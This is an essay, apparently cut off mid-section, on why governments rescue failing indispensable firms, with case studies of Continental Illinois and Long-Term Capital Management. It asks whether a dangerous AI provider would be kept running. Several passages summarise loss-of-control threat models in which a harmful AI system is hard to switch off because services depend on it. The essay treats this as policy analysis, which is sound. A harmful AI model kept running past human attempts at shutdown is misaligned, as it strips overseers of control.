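# Why governments rescue indispensable firms in a crisis, and whether a dangerous AI provider would be kept running

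## What a rescue is and which firms are called indispensable

A rescue, or bailout, is public money, a public guarantee, or private money arranged by officials that keeps a failing firm operating. Governments have rescued banks, carmakers and an aircraft manufacturer, often after the firm's own decisions had given them good reason to let it close. They usually say they did so because the firm was indispensable, meaning it was so large, so closely connected or so hard to replace that its sudden closure would have badly harmed people who had no part in its mistakes.

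Some writers expect the same treatment for a dangerous AI provider, meaning a company that develops AI models and runs them for customers. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on the duty to regulate AI, argues that people could not simply unplug a system that had become a threat, partly because switching off AI that runs inside power grids, communication networks and the financial system might disrupt civilization itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more moderate claim that an organization may have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system and still find it hard to do so, because it has no workable alternative. The paper does not treat this as inevitable, since independent fallback systems, staff who can still do the work and rehearsed transitions all make an interruption less disruptive.

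Unlike the banks that governments rescued, which had run out of money or were about to, a dangerous AI provider might be very profitable. Keeping it running might cost the treasury nothing, because officials would only have to refrain from ordering it to stop. Past rescues are therefore directly relevant to what happens when an AI provider goes broke, but relevant only by analogy to what happens when its models do harm.

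### Short of cash, or insolvent

A firm is short of cash when it cannot make the payments due today, and insolvent when everything it owns is worth less than what it owes. A firm can be short of cash without being insolvent, and much of the argument about rescues is about which problem officials were facing.

Suppose a bank has $15 million in cash and $85 million in loans that borrowers will repay over many years. It owes its depositors $90 million. The remaining $10 million is the shareholders' capital, which absorbs losses, so the bank is solvent. Then depositors ask for $30 million in a single week. The bank pays half from its cash and has to sell loans quickly to raise the other $15 million. Buyers who know it is in a hurry offer 60 cents on the dollar, so it must sell $25 million of loans. It loses $10 million on the sale, which was all its capital. It now has $60 million of loans against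 $60 million of deposits, and one more forced sale will make it insolvent. Depositors can foresee this, so anyone who suspects that the others will withdraw does best to withdraw first. A run can therefore ruin a bank whose loans were sound.

A lender of last resort, normally the central bank, can stop this sequence. It lends the bank the missing $15 million and takes some of the loans as collateral, so the bank sells nothing at a loss and its capital stays at $10 million. But this only works if the loans are good. If they had been worth $70 million from the start, the bank would have been insolvent before the run began. The central bank's money would only have let the first depositors withdraw everything, while the loss fell on the remaining depositors or on the deposit insurer.

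During a run it is hard to tell which kind of bank this is, because people disagree about what its loans are worth. The Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* describes a bank where real losses came first. Bank of the Commonwealth, in Detroit, had bet heavily on long-term municipal bonds, which lost much of their value when interest rates rose in 1969. The Federal Reserve then refused it permission to open a branch in the Bahamas. Such refusals are public, so lenders learned that the bank was weak and stopped funding it. By the summer of 1970 it had borrowed as much as $335 million from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. The borrowing kept it liquid but didn't make up its losses on the bonds, and in 1972 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, had to bail it out.

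An AI provider has no depositors, so it cannot suffer a run in quite this form, but it can still run short of cash if lenders refuse to renew their loans and investors decline to put in more money. Whether it was also insolvent would depend on what its models and data centres were worth, and people would presumably disagree about that as well.

### The legal routes, and what each can save

In a bankruptcy reorganization, a court stops creditors from collecting while the firm keeps operating and negotiates a plan to reduce its debts. In a receivership, an official takes control of the firm to sell or liquidate it. In a conservatorship, an official also takes control, but to preserve the firm. The US housing-finance regulator, FHFA, placed the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in conservatorship in September 2008 to conserve their assets and make them solvent again.

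In resolution, an authority takes over a failing bank and imposes losses outside ordinary bankruptcy. The Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates financial regulators, says on its page *Effective Resolution Regimes and Policies* that the aim is to protect the functions that markets or the wider economy cannot do without, while shareholders and creditors bear the losses. One tool is the bail-in, which writes down creditors' claims or converts them into shares. Authorities also ask large banks to write a living will, a plan for their own closure. Nationalization makes the state the owner, temporarily or permanently, and a government can combine it with other routes. A wind-down closes a firm in steps by selling, transferring or ending its useful activities.

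When people say that a government "saved" a firm, they could mean that it saved the owners, the managers, the creditors, the legal entity or the activity. Creditors here include counterparties, the other parties to the firm's financial contracts, who lose money if it cannot pay.

Suppose a company called Marlow runs the payroll for several thousand employers. It owes $900 million, and its assets would sell for $600 million. On a Friday evening a court appoints a receiver, who dismisses the board and the chief executive. Over the weekend the receiver moves the software, staff and customer contracts into a new company and sells it to a competitor for $400 million. On Monday two million people are paid as usual. Marlow's shareholders lose everything. Its creditors share the $400 million and another $200 million from the remaining assets, or about 67 cents on the dollar. Some months later the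 receiver dissolves Marlow. The activity has survived, but the owners, managers and legal entity are gone, and the creditors have taken a loss. If the government had guaranteed all of Marlow's debts instead, the company could have survived with its owners and managers in place, and its creditors could have been repaid in full.

Most failed American banks ended roughly as Marlow did, though often on better terms for their creditors. In the 1970s and early 1980s the FDIC could pay off a failing bank's depositors and liquidate it, help a healthy bank buy it, or keep it open. About 72% of commercial bank failures between 1970 and 1984 ended in a purchase, according to the Cleveland Fed paper. The FDIC bailed out banks when it could not find an acceptable buyer. Michigan law, for example, barred out-of-state banks from buying Commonwealth, and the three largest banks in Detroit already held 77%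 of the city's deposits. The bailout still hurt Commonwealth's owners, cutting the par value of their stock from $45.5 million to $7.9 million.

Marlow was an easy case because payroll is harmless. With a dangerous AI provider, the activity itself may be the hazard, and a receiver who transferred the model to a new owner would transfer the danger too. The useful distinction here is between the customer's task and the model that performs it. A hospital that needs its notes summarized doesn't need a particular model, provided another can do the task as well. A model withdrawal, which ends access to one model while its provider continues to operate, relies on this distinction. Separating the task from the model may be much messier in practice than selling a payroll business.

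### Which firms count as indispensable

The phrase "too big to fail" became common after a 1984 congressional hearing on the bailout of the Chicago bank Continental Illinois. According to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*, the Comptroller of the Currency, C. T. Conover, admitted that "we don't have a way right ..." to manage the failure of the nation's largest banks. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." Marketplace (2023) notes that he was probably not the first to use the words. The policy is older than the hearing, and *Origins of Too-Big-to-Fail Policy* (Nurisso and Prescott, 2017) traces it to the Commonwealth bailout of 1972.

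An FDIC history of the period calls the phrase a "rather inaccurate sobriquet" for treating large banks differently from small ones, and size was only part of the reason for that treatment. The law at the time let the FDIC keep a failing bank open only if the bank was essential to its community. Congress seems to have written that rule with the only bank in a small rural town in mind. The FDIC found that Commonwealth qualified because it served Black residents of Detroit, it helped keep the region's banking competitive, and its closure might have affected public confidence.

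Regulators now use a formula to identify global systemically important banks. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks*, in the version effective from January 2021, scores each large bank on size, interconnectedness, substitutability, complexity and cross-border activity, each weighted 20%. A bank's score on an indicator is its share of the total for all banks in the sample, in hundredths of a percentage point, so a bank with 3% of the total scores 300. Banks that score above 130 overall go on the list, and supervisors can add others in exceptional cases. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) names 29. Listed banks must hold extra capital and enough debt that can absorb losses, plan for their own resolution, and accept closer supervision. Gandel reported for Reuters in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital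 buffer rises* (2026) that the 2026 list also has 29 banks and that JPMorgan alone has the highest capital surcharge, 2.5%.

Applying the five criteria to an AI provider takes some guesswork. Size matters for a bank because rivals cannot quickly take over a large share of the market's business. For AI, the equivalent measure would be the share of customers' work that passes through one provider's models. Market value is a poor substitute for that. Quartz reported in late 2025 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was valued at $500 billion, but a valuation largely reflects expected future profits, and investors bear most of the loss if those profits don't materialize.

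Interconnection is more worrying. Some of it is ordinary finance. Quartz put OpenAI's agreements with chip and cloud companies at $1.1 trillion, and Axios (2025) described how Nvidia's AI chips serve as collateral for billions of dollars of loans, which would be less secure if demand for the chips fell. Firms' shared reliance on one AI model is another kind of interconnection, with no close equivalent on the Basel list. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, considers a population of AI agents (systems that take actions rather than only make predictions) all built on the same model. In their analysis, adding more agents never reduces the average loss in the worst cases below a certain level. If a company buys software from three vendors that all use the same model, none is a backup for the others.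 *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) likewise says that an outage or exploited vulnerability would reach every firm using the model at once. It predicts that Britain will bring major AI and cloud providers under its Critical Third Parties regime, a set of rules for outside suppliers on which the financial system relies.

Commentators disagree about whether other companies could replace a failed AI provider. After OpenAI's finance chief floated a federal "backstop" for its borrowing in November 2025, the White House adviser David Sacks ruled out a bailout. He said the country had at least five frontier developers and "If one fails, others will take its place." The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, agrees that needing AI does not directly mean needing OpenAI, but he doubts the rest of the industry could survive OpenAI's collapse, given the deals that link the companies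 and the effect on investor sentiment. They could both be right, because Sacks describes one company failing alone and Leicht describes a failure that also brings down the substitutes. If rivals can take over the work, and have the spare computing capacity to do it, then dependence is a weak excuse for leaving a dangerous provider in business.

More complex firms take longer to close. To judge a bank's complexity, the Basel Committee looks at its derivatives and at assets without a market price. For an AI provider, the equivalents would be customized models, agents that hold customers' passwords, and data-centre contracts. Cross-border activity makes a closure harder to coordinate. Leicht notes that foreign governments are relying on OpenAI for software and infrastructure, so a shutdown ordered by the US government could interrupt services abroad and lead allies to protest.

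*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) proposes applying the bank approach directly to AI companies, with obligations that grow with a company's systemic importance. That seems sensible as preparation. But the Basel Committee deliberately measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. An equivalent score for an AI provider would measure the harm from stopping it but not the harm from letting it continue. A high score would therefore be a reason to build fallbacks early, but an official could not use it alone to decide whether to keep the provider running.

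### When a rescue counts as bias

Rescue bias is a tendency to rescue firms more often than is best, once the effects on later behaviour are counted. The main effect is moral hazard, in which firms take more risk because they expect someone else to bear part of the loss. A long list of rescues does not by itself prove rescue bias, because each one might have been justified despite these effects.

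Officials should compare the cost of a rescue with the expected loss from contagion, which is the chance of contagion multiplied by the loss it would cause. Contagion is the spread of failure to other firms through direct losses, panic or forced sales. Suppose a rescue costs $10 billion, including moral hazard, and officials see a 20% chance of contagion that would cost $100 billion. The expected loss from doing nothing is $20 billion, so they should rescue the firm. Yet in four out of five such cases the firm would have failed without contagion, and critics would look back on the $10 billion as a gift. One rescue that looks unnecessary in hindsight is therefore weak evidence that officials were biased.

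Better evidence of bias would be a pattern of rescuing firms too small for their failure to have threatened others. The Cleveland Fed paper suggests that there is one. Commonwealth's assets were about 0.1% of US GDP, and those of First Pennsylvania, which the FDIC bailed out in 1980, were about 0.3%. Scaled to the banking industry of 2016, they would have ranked as the 53rd and 32nd largest US commercial banks. The paper argues that markets could probably have coped with their failure, and it attributes the rescues to time inconsistency, meaning that a policy of refusing bailouts is best to announce in advance but no longer looks best when a bank is about to close. This is suggestive, but it is a judgement about contagion rather than a measurement of it, and it relies on size, to which the Basel formula gives only a fifth of the weight. Other evidence of bias would be officials paying for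 a rescue when a workable wind-down would have protected the same activity for less, or making choices that followed votes and donations more closely than exposure. The sample should also include failures that officials allowed, including any that turned out to cost far more than a rescue would have.

Anyone deciding whether to rescue a dangerous AI provider would have to consider the harm its models might do while they kept running. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering methods to AI, lists reasons people might refuse to take a system offline even when they see that they should. Critical services may depend on it, organizations may earn money from it, powerful investors may resist, or decision-makers may have staked their reputations on it. Only the dependence of critical services is clearly a public reason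 for delay, and even that has to be weighed against the danger. Lost revenue matters too, but much of it is a private loss. An official who kept a system running to protect an investor or a reputation would be showing bias in the sense defined here.

There are four competing views of government rescues. Some economists and officials think that governments step in to stop losses from spreading, and that they are often right to do so. Critics reply that every rescue breaks a promise not to pay and so makes another crisis more likely. Others argue that politicians save the firms whose workers, owners or creditors can reward or punish them. A fourth group thinks governments do not have to choose between rescue and collapse, because with preparation they can wind down even an indispensable firm and preserve the parts that other people need.

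## The case for rescue when losses may spread

Officials who have carried out rescues often agree with their critics that the firm brought its trouble on itself. William Isaac, who chaired the FDIC when it rescued Continental Illinois in 1984, told Congress that the bank's management "made serious mistakes and has no one to blame but itself." William McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, testified that the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had taken larger and larger positions, and that success had perhaps made its partners overconfident. Both men still thought that a sudden closure would hurt people who had never dealt with the firm, and that nobody could know in advance how badly.

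### How failure spreads

The simplest way for losses to spread is directly, from a failed firm to its creditors. A small bank with $7 million of capital might have $10 million on deposit at a large bank when the large bank closes. If creditors eventually recover 80 cents on the dollar, the small bank loses $2 million and survives. If they recover 25 cents, it loses $7.5 million and is insolvent, and its own creditors then face the same problem. Even in the better case, the small bank may wait years for its money and could run out of cash in the meantime.

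Runs can spread between similar firms even when they have no financial ties. Depositors who see a bank fail because of bad oil loans will look for other banks that lent to oil companies. They can't inspect the loans, so they withdraw to be safe. Kaufman (1988) explains in *Bank Runs* that the harm depends on where the money goes. If depositors move it to another bank, the banking system has as much money as before, and the bank that gains deposits can lend to the one that lost them. If they buy Treasury bonds, the seller usually puts the proceeds in some other bank. But if people no longer trust any bank and hold cash, all banks lose funding together, and sound ones fail unless the central bank replaces the money.

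Forced sales can ruin firms that have no depositors. Suppose two funds have never done business with each other but hold the same kind of corporate bond. One fails, and its lenders seize $20 billion of the bonds and sell them within a week, which pushes the price down 5%. The other fund holds $40 billion of them and has $2 billion of capital. The fall in price costs it $2 billion, so it fails too, and its lenders also start selling. Cross-default clauses, under which a default on one contract counts as a default on others, can make this happen at once. CBS News reported that Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, feared a fire sale of this kind if Long-Term Capital missed some payments.

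Nobody can measure these effects over a weekend. Officials may be able to list a failing bank's creditors, but the creditors' losses will depend on what the bank's assets sell for, and selling them takes months or years. Whether depositors run on a second bank depends on what they expect other depositors to do, and one rumour can change that. To estimate the damage from forced sales, officials would need to know who else holds the same assets and how much those holders have borrowed, which firms don't publish. When officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited Long-Term Capital on a Sunday in September 1998, three days before its rescue was agreed, they found that its positions were much larger than the rest of the market imagined.

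More time might not have helped much. The Congressional Budget Office studied the Continental rescue in October 1984, almost five months after it began. It found "no reliable way to predict" the secondary effects, according to the House Banking Committee's staff report *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985). Even its estimates of the direct cost to the federal budget ranged from a gain of $0.2 billion to a loss of $3.8 billion.

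### The rescue test when the chance is unknown

Officials must decide whether to rescue a firm without knowing the chance that its failure would spread. They can still reason about that chance with the rescue test, which compares a rescue's cost with the expected loss from contagion. A rescue is worth it if the chance of contagion is at least the rescue's cost divided by the loss contagion would cause. If the rescue costs $5 billion and a general crisis would cost $1,000 billion, that threshold is 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

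An official who wants to let the firm fail must therefore be confident that the chance is below 0.5%, or one in 200. If one adviser puts the chance at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%, an official who trusts them equally would estimate 2.55%, about five times the threshold. Even if the official gives the first adviser 90% of the weight, the estimate is 0.59%, still high enough to justify a rescue. Uncertainty favours rescue here because the threshold is so close to zero that the true chance can be only slightly below it but could be far above it.

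The other part of the argument is that officials can close a rescued firm later but cannot bring back one that has collapsed. This can justify temporary help even when a full rescue seems to cost more than it is worth. With a 0.4% chance of contagion, letting the firm fail has an expected cost of $4 billion, and rescuing it costs $5 billion. If $1 billion of temporary support gave officials time to find out whether the failure would spread, they would pay for the full rescue only in the 0.4% of cases that need it. The expected cost would be $1.02 billion, less than either alternative. In practice, officials would learn less from temporary support than this example assumes, and it may commit them to more than they intended.

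An obvious weakness of the argument is that the $1,000 billion is also a guess. If the loss would be $50 billion, the threshold rises to 10%, and an uncertain official could reasonably refuse. The test also assumes that a rescue prevents the crisis, when it might only delay it. Because the test can be used to defend almost any rescue if the imagined disaster is large enough, officials should have a specific reason to think the chance exceeds the threshold, such as known creditors who would fail or markets already under strain. Critics of rescues also consider moral hazard the largest part of the cost.

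### Continental Illinois, 1984

Continental set out in 1976 to become one of the three largest commercial lenders in the United States, and had succeeded by 1981. Illinois law restricted it to its main office and two nearby facilities, so it had few ordinary depositors and relied on large short-term deposits and loans, many from abroad. By 1984 it had to raise about $8 billion every day, a fifth of its funding. It had also bought $1 billion of loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that lent recklessly for oil and gas exploration.

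Penn Square failed in July 1982. The FDIC paid off the insured depositors and left Continental to bear its losses on the loans it had bought from Penn Square. Isaac said later that the FDIC could have bailed out Continental then, much less visibly, by merging Penn Square into another bank and taking back the loans. The law's cost test stood in the way. Isaac also thought that the managers and shareholders of the banks that had bought the loans should answer for them, so he evidently did not favor rescuing banks automatically.

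Continental's bad loans had reached $2.3 billion by early 1984. On 9 May Reuters asked the bank about rumours that it was heading for bankruptcy, and foreign depositors began to withdraw their money. The Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's federal supervisor, issued an unusual public statement saying that his office knew of nothing in the bank's published accounts to justify the rumours, but the run continued. Time's *Rumors and rising interest rates send jitters through the banking world* quoted a Continental vice president as saying, "Capital is the world's most cowardly commodity." The bank owed the Federal Reserve $850 million on 9 May and $4.7 billion a week later.

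Isaac described four options. The FDIC could close Continental and pay the insured depositors, but they held only slightly more than $3 billion. Other creditors had claims of over $30 billion, which he expected to stay frozen for years. A merger within days was probably impossible, and a buyer with no time to examine the bank would have wanted a large subsidy. Permanent aid was premature because the FDIC knew too little about the bank, so temporary aid was the remaining option.

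The FDIC and the other bank regulators announced the rescue on 17 May. Continental received $2 billion of capital, including $500 million from commercial banks. The Federal Reserve promised to meet the bank's need for cash, and 24 large banks agreed to lend it more than $5.3 billion. The FDIC also promised to protect all depositors and other general creditors in full, although deposit insurance covered only up to $100,000.

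Isaac said that the package "worked precisely as intended," but by his own figures, Continental's borrowing from the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the supporting banks fell from $9.4 billion on 18 May to $8.2 billion a month later, then rose to $12.6 billion by 26 July. He attributed the renewed run to worries about what the permanent solution would be. The promise also removed much of the flexibility that temporary aid was meant to preserve. Officials could still choose between a merger and a direct rescue, but they could no longer close the bank and impose losses on its creditors.

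They failed to find an acceptable buyer, and on 26 July they announced the permanent rescue. The FDIC paid $3.5 billion for problem loans that the bank valued at $4.5 billion, and put $1 billion of new capital into the parent company. In return it received the right to 80% of the parent's shares. The existing shareholders kept 20%, which they would forfeit if the FDIC lost enough on the loans. The FDIC took that 20% in 1989 and sold its last shares in 1991.

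The FDIC removed the top managers and the board, and it acquired the bank's legal claims against them. Isaac denied that there had been a bailout, since the owners and managers fared as they would have if the bank had failed. Creditors fared much better. Even the parent company's bondholders avoided losses, because the terms of their bonds prevented the FDIC from putting its capital directly into the bank.

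Isaac told Congress in October 1984 that the FDIC's losses would be modest and that it might even make a profit. Two years later, Continental estimated that the FDIC would lose between $1.39 billion and $1.71 billion on the loans it had taken over so far, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDIC May Lose $1.7 Billion on Continental Loans*. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"* puts the final cost at about $1.1 billion, or 3.27% of the bank's assets. If we ignore moral hazard, a 1% chance of preventing a $110 billion crisis would have justified that cost.

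### How many banks would Continental have taken down?

The most specific evidence of danger concerned correspondent banks, small banks that keep money at a large one and rely on it for services such as clearing checks. Almost 2,300 of them had deposits at Continental, totaling nearly $6 billion. The FDIC counted 66 whose deposits there exceeded their capital, and another 113 whose deposits equaled between half and all of it.

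These figures exaggerate the danger. The House Banking Committee's staff objected that the FDIC had ignored both the insured $100,000 of each deposit and the money creditors would recover from Continental's assets. Isaac replied that he had never claimed all of these banks would fail. He expected them to lose more than $1 billion and a number of them to fail as a result, and he pointed out that their money would be frozen during a long liquidation.

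His estimate implies a loss of at least 17 cents on each dollar. At that rate, a correspondent bank with an amount equal to its capital in Continental would have lost about a sixth of that capital. Only a bank with roughly six times its capital there would have become insolvent. The table gives the same calculation for other loss rates, ignoring deposit insurance, which would have reduced the losses.

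| Loss on each dollar deposited | Where the rate comes from | Deposit that would wipe out a correspondent's capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3.27% | FDIC's final cost on Continental, as a share of assets | about 31 times its capital |
| 17% | Isaac's estimate of $1 billion lost on $6 billion | about 6 times |
| 22.67% | Texas American Bancshares, the highest rate in the FDIC's comparison of large failures | about 4.4 times |
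| 100% | creditors recover nothing | equal to its capital |

The 113 banks in the second group could not have become insolvent from this loss alone even if Continental had paid its creditors nothing. The direct losses could therefore have made at most 66 banks insolvent, and probably far fewer. Fernand St Germain, who chaired the House committee, said the correspondents and the banking system would have survived without the rescue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Panel Claims U.S. Won't Let Big Banks Fail* (1985).

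St Germain is probably right about most of the correspondents, but the wider banking system could still have been at risk. A solvent bank that cannot reach its money may still have to close. Officials were also worried about large banks that already looked weak, among them First Chicago, Bank of America and Manufacturers Hanover. A week after the May package, rumours about funding problems at Manufacturers Hanover cut its share price by 11% in one day, and shares in other major banks fell too, even though the FDIC had just promised to protect every general creditor of Continental. The reaction would probably have been worse if those creditors had lost money, though nobody can say how much worse. The argument for the rescue therefore depends more on the risk of runs at similar banks than on the correspondents, although the most memorable figures are about the correspondents.

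### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

Long-Term Capital was a private partnership for wealthy investors that bet that unusual gaps between interest rates would narrow. When corporate bonds paid much more than Treasury bonds, for example, it bought corporate bonds and bet against Treasuries. It earned more than 40% in both 1995 and 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* attributes the fear of contagion to the fund's extensive leverage, or its use of borrowing and derivatives to hold positions far larger than its own capital.

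Leverage rises as a fund loses money. A fund that holds $100 of assets on $4 of capital has leverage of 25 to 1. If the assets fall by 2%, it has $98 of assets and $2 of capital, so its leverage is 49 to 1 even though it has borrowed no more. Long-Term Capital had already returned money to its investors, apparently without reducing its risks. In August 1998 Russia effectively devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts, and investors around the world moved into Treasuries. The fund had expected the gaps to narrow, but they widened. By the end of the month, the fund was down 52% for the year.

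McDonough said that if the fund defaulted, more than 75 counterparties would rush to close out hundreds of billions of dollars of transactions at the same time. He thought they might lose several billion dollars between them, but said that this was not a sufficient reason for the New York Fed to get involved. He was worried about investors who had no dealings with the fund. Prices might move so violently that some credit markets would stop working for a day or longer, lenders would cut back, and ordinary businesses would pay more to borrow. He added that he might have judged differently if markets had not just been through the shock of August. CNNfn's *Fed chief defends bailout* (1998) reports that Greenspan also stressed the possible damage to firms not directly involved with the fund.

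On 22 September the New York Fed invited Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan to discuss what to do, and UBS soon joined them. Two working groups considered taking over the fund's positions and decided this was not feasible. A third drew up a plan for a consortium of firms to put in new capital. Everyone agreed to treat this plan as a last resort.

The next morning a group of investors offered to buy the fund's portfolio and asked for an answer by 12:30. Warren Buffett was behind the offer, though McDonough's testimony does not name him. McDonough suspended the consortium's meeting for about two hours to let the fund consider the offer. The fund did not accept by the deadline, and the investors would not extend it. The consortium's meeting then resumed, and 14 banks and securities firms agreed to take part, while two declined. CNNfn put the total at $3.5 billion. The 14 firms took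 control of the portfolio, and the original owners suffered what McDonough called a severe hit. He said that no public money was spent or promised and that no Federal Reserve official pressured anyone. Greenspan (1998), in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management*, described the New York Fed's aim as simply to make an orderly private solution more likely.

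The rejected offer weakens the officials' case, because it suggests that the alternative to their consortium may have been a private sale on harsher terms. The partners knew about the consortium when they considered the offer, since its organizers had called them the evening before to discuss terms. Knowing this may have made them more willing to let the deadline pass. But McDonough stopped work on the consortium while the offer was open, and once the offer lapsed there was no other buyer.

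No public money was at stake in this case, so the rescue test is of little use unless it counts moral hazard. Without it, any chance of contagion would justify a rescue that cost nothing. Paul Volcker, Greenspan's predecessor, asked why the federal government should put its weight behind a private investor. His question was about what other funds would expect in future.

### Was the danger overstated?

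Kaufman thinks officials and the public fear bank runs too much because they remember the Great Depression. He reviewed American banking before federal deposit insurance began in 1934 and concluded that failures probably spread nationwide in only two periods, 1893 and 1929–33. Hundreds of banks failed every year in the 1920s with little effect on banks elsewhere. Most runs moved money from weak banks to stronger ones.

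If the chance of contagion were the same for every bank, this record would imply a chance far below 0.5%. But nearly all of those banks were small, and the chance was presumably higher for Continental, the country's seventh-largest bank. Kaufman's explanation for the record also makes it less reassuring about 1984. He says that around 1900 banks had capital of close to 25% of their assets, and the authorities closed insolvent ones quickly. Continental's capital was about 4%, and the other large American banks had little more. A history of bank runs is also weak evidence about Long-Term Capital, where the danger came from forced sales.

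The officials replied that they could not responsibly let Continental's creditors take losses just to see what would happen. C. T. Conover, the Comptroller of the Currency in 1984, said that such losses might have caused a national or even international crisis, and that "None of us wanted to find out." This was a reasonable position, but later observers can't tell from the outcome whether the rescue prevented a crisis or was never needed. Better evidence would have to come from a case in which officials let a large, closely connected firm fail, as they did with Lehman Brothers in 2008.

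## The case that rescue breaks a promise and invites the next crisis

The rescue test applies to a firm that is already failing. Critics of rescues focus on the earlier point when the firm and its lenders decide how much risk to take, and they think that expecting a rescue leads them to take more. If the critics are right, officials could make the best available choice in every crisis and still face far more crises than if everyone expected them to refuse.

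### Why governments break the promise

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the standard account of this problem, describes a government that does not want anyone to build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure that the government would never pay for dams and levees, they would build elsewhere. But once the houses are there, flood protection is worth the money. People foresee this, so they build on the flood plain, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees.

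The problem arises because officials choose after the houses are built. They treat the houses as fixed and ignore that people built there because they anticipated this choice. Kydland and Prescott show that picking the best policy at each moment is best overall only if people's earlier decisions did not depend on what they expected, or did not affect welfare. They thought it "hard to fault" a policymaker who acts this way, since the policymaker takes every later consequence into account.

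Suppose that once a crisis has begun, letting a firm fail would cost $100 billion and rescuing it would cost $20 billion. Firms that expect a rescue take more risk, so a crisis happens 30% of the time. If they expected none, it would happen 5% of the time. A policy of rescuing firms therefore costs $6 billion on average, while a promise never to rescue them costs $5 billion, provided that everyone believes it and the government keeps it. So the government should make the promise. But if a crisis comes anyway, the government will pay $20 billion for a rescue rather than lose $100 billion. Firms foresee this and take the extra risk despite the promise, so the average cost is still $6 billion.

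Promising not to rescue is only slightly better here. Failure costs five times as much as rescue, so refusing is better only if the expectation of rescue makes crises more than five times as common. If crises happened 20% of the time instead of 30%, rescuing would cost $4 billion on average, and the government should rescue every time. The ratio was also about five for the official who averaged two advisers' estimates of the chance of contagion. Moral hazard can therefore make crises more common without justifying a refusal to rescue.

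In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, Chari and Kehoe (2016) argue that even a benevolent government will rescue firms to avoid costly bankruptcies, although it would commit itself not to if it could. Governments do keep some promises that are tempting to break, such as patent protection. Kydland and Prescott point out that once something has been invented, everyone but the inventor would be better off if the government refused to protect the patent, but few people would seriously propose it. That is probably because new inventors are always watching how the government treats earlier ones. Large bank failures are rarer than new inventions, and refusing a rescue does damage within days.

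Stern, then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and Feldman applied this reasoning to banks in *Too Big To Fail* (2003). They argue that a government will certainly breach a pledge of "no bailouts ever", because the pledge doesn't reduce officials' fear of contagion. They would rather reduce the damage that a failure does. In the example, if preparation cut the cost of failure from $100 billion to $15 billion, the government would prefer to let the firm fail. Firms would know this, and the average cost would drop to $0.75 billion. Stern and Feldman are encouraged by the record of central banks, which persuaded people to expect low inflation when few had thought it possible. The comparison may be a little generous, since a central bank can show its resolve every month, while a government might get one chance in a decade.

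They also quote the economist Thomas Mayer, who warned in 1975 that support for one large bank would spread to medium-sized banks, then small ones, then other financial institutions and finally other firms. American support did spread, though not in that order. According to the FDIC's *History of the Eighties*, the FDIC gained the power in 1950 to keep an essential bank open and said it would use that power sparingly. It did not use it until 1971, then used it five times by 1980 and again for Continental. In March 2008 the Federal Reserve began lending to investment banks for the first time.

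Officials have also refused to rescue firms said to be too big to fail. In late 2001, MJK Clearing, a medium-sized broker in Minneapolis, was in severe difficulty. Its lawyer told the Minneapolis Fed that the firm was too big to fail, and the Fed heard that around 200,000 customers would suffer. The Fed gave no help, and these claims turned out to be exaggerated. Stern and Feldman took the episode as a warning of how readily people make the too-big-to-fail argument.

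### How protecting creditors encourages risk

Stern and Feldman define too-big-to-fail protection as discretionary support for a bank's uninsured creditors. Creditors who expect this support have less reason to watch the bank or to charge it more for taking risks. The prospect of a rescue can therefore encourage risk-taking even though managers and shareholders often do badly in one, as Continental's did.

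Suppose a bank has $10 million from its shareholders and $90 million from lenders who could safely earn 4% elsewhere. It can make safe loans that will be worth $106 million in a year, or risky loans that have a 90% chance of being worth $112 million and a 10% chance of being worth $40 million. The risky loans are worth less on average, $104.8 million.

If lenders expect the government to repay them whatever happens, they charge 4%, and the bank owes them $93.6 million at the end of the year. The shareholders would make $12.4 million from the safe loans. They have a 90% chance of making $18.4 million from the risky loans, which is worth about $16.6 million on average, so they choose the risky loans. If lenders expect no help, and can see which loans the bank is making, they charge about 10.6% to finance the risky ones. The shareholders can then expect only $11.2 million from the risky loans,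 less than the $12.4 million from the safe ones, so they choose the safe loans. Shareholders are wiped out if the bank fails in either case, so their choice changes only because the interest rate does.

The example assumes that lenders can see what the bank is doing. Continental's foreign depositors kept funding it for almost two years after Penn Square failed. They may have expected a rescue, or they may have paid little attention. If lenders usually notice trouble late and then run, exposing them to losses will produce less discipline and more panic than the example suggests.

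Depositors had a reason to prefer large banks. Between 1986 and 1991, failed institutions had average assets of about $65 million when the FDIC paid off only insured deposits, and about $200 million when uninsured depositors also escaped losses. The FDIC history acknowledges that this pattern encouraged people to place large deposits in larger banks.

### When many firms fail together

A bank can also make its own rescue more likely by failing at the same time as its rivals. A healthy bank can buy a single failed bank, but if most banks fail, few healthy buyers are left, and investors from outside banking would make worse use of the loans. The government may then find a rescue cheaper than liquidation. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Too many to fail*, modeled this with two banks that decide whether to lend to the same industry or to different ones.

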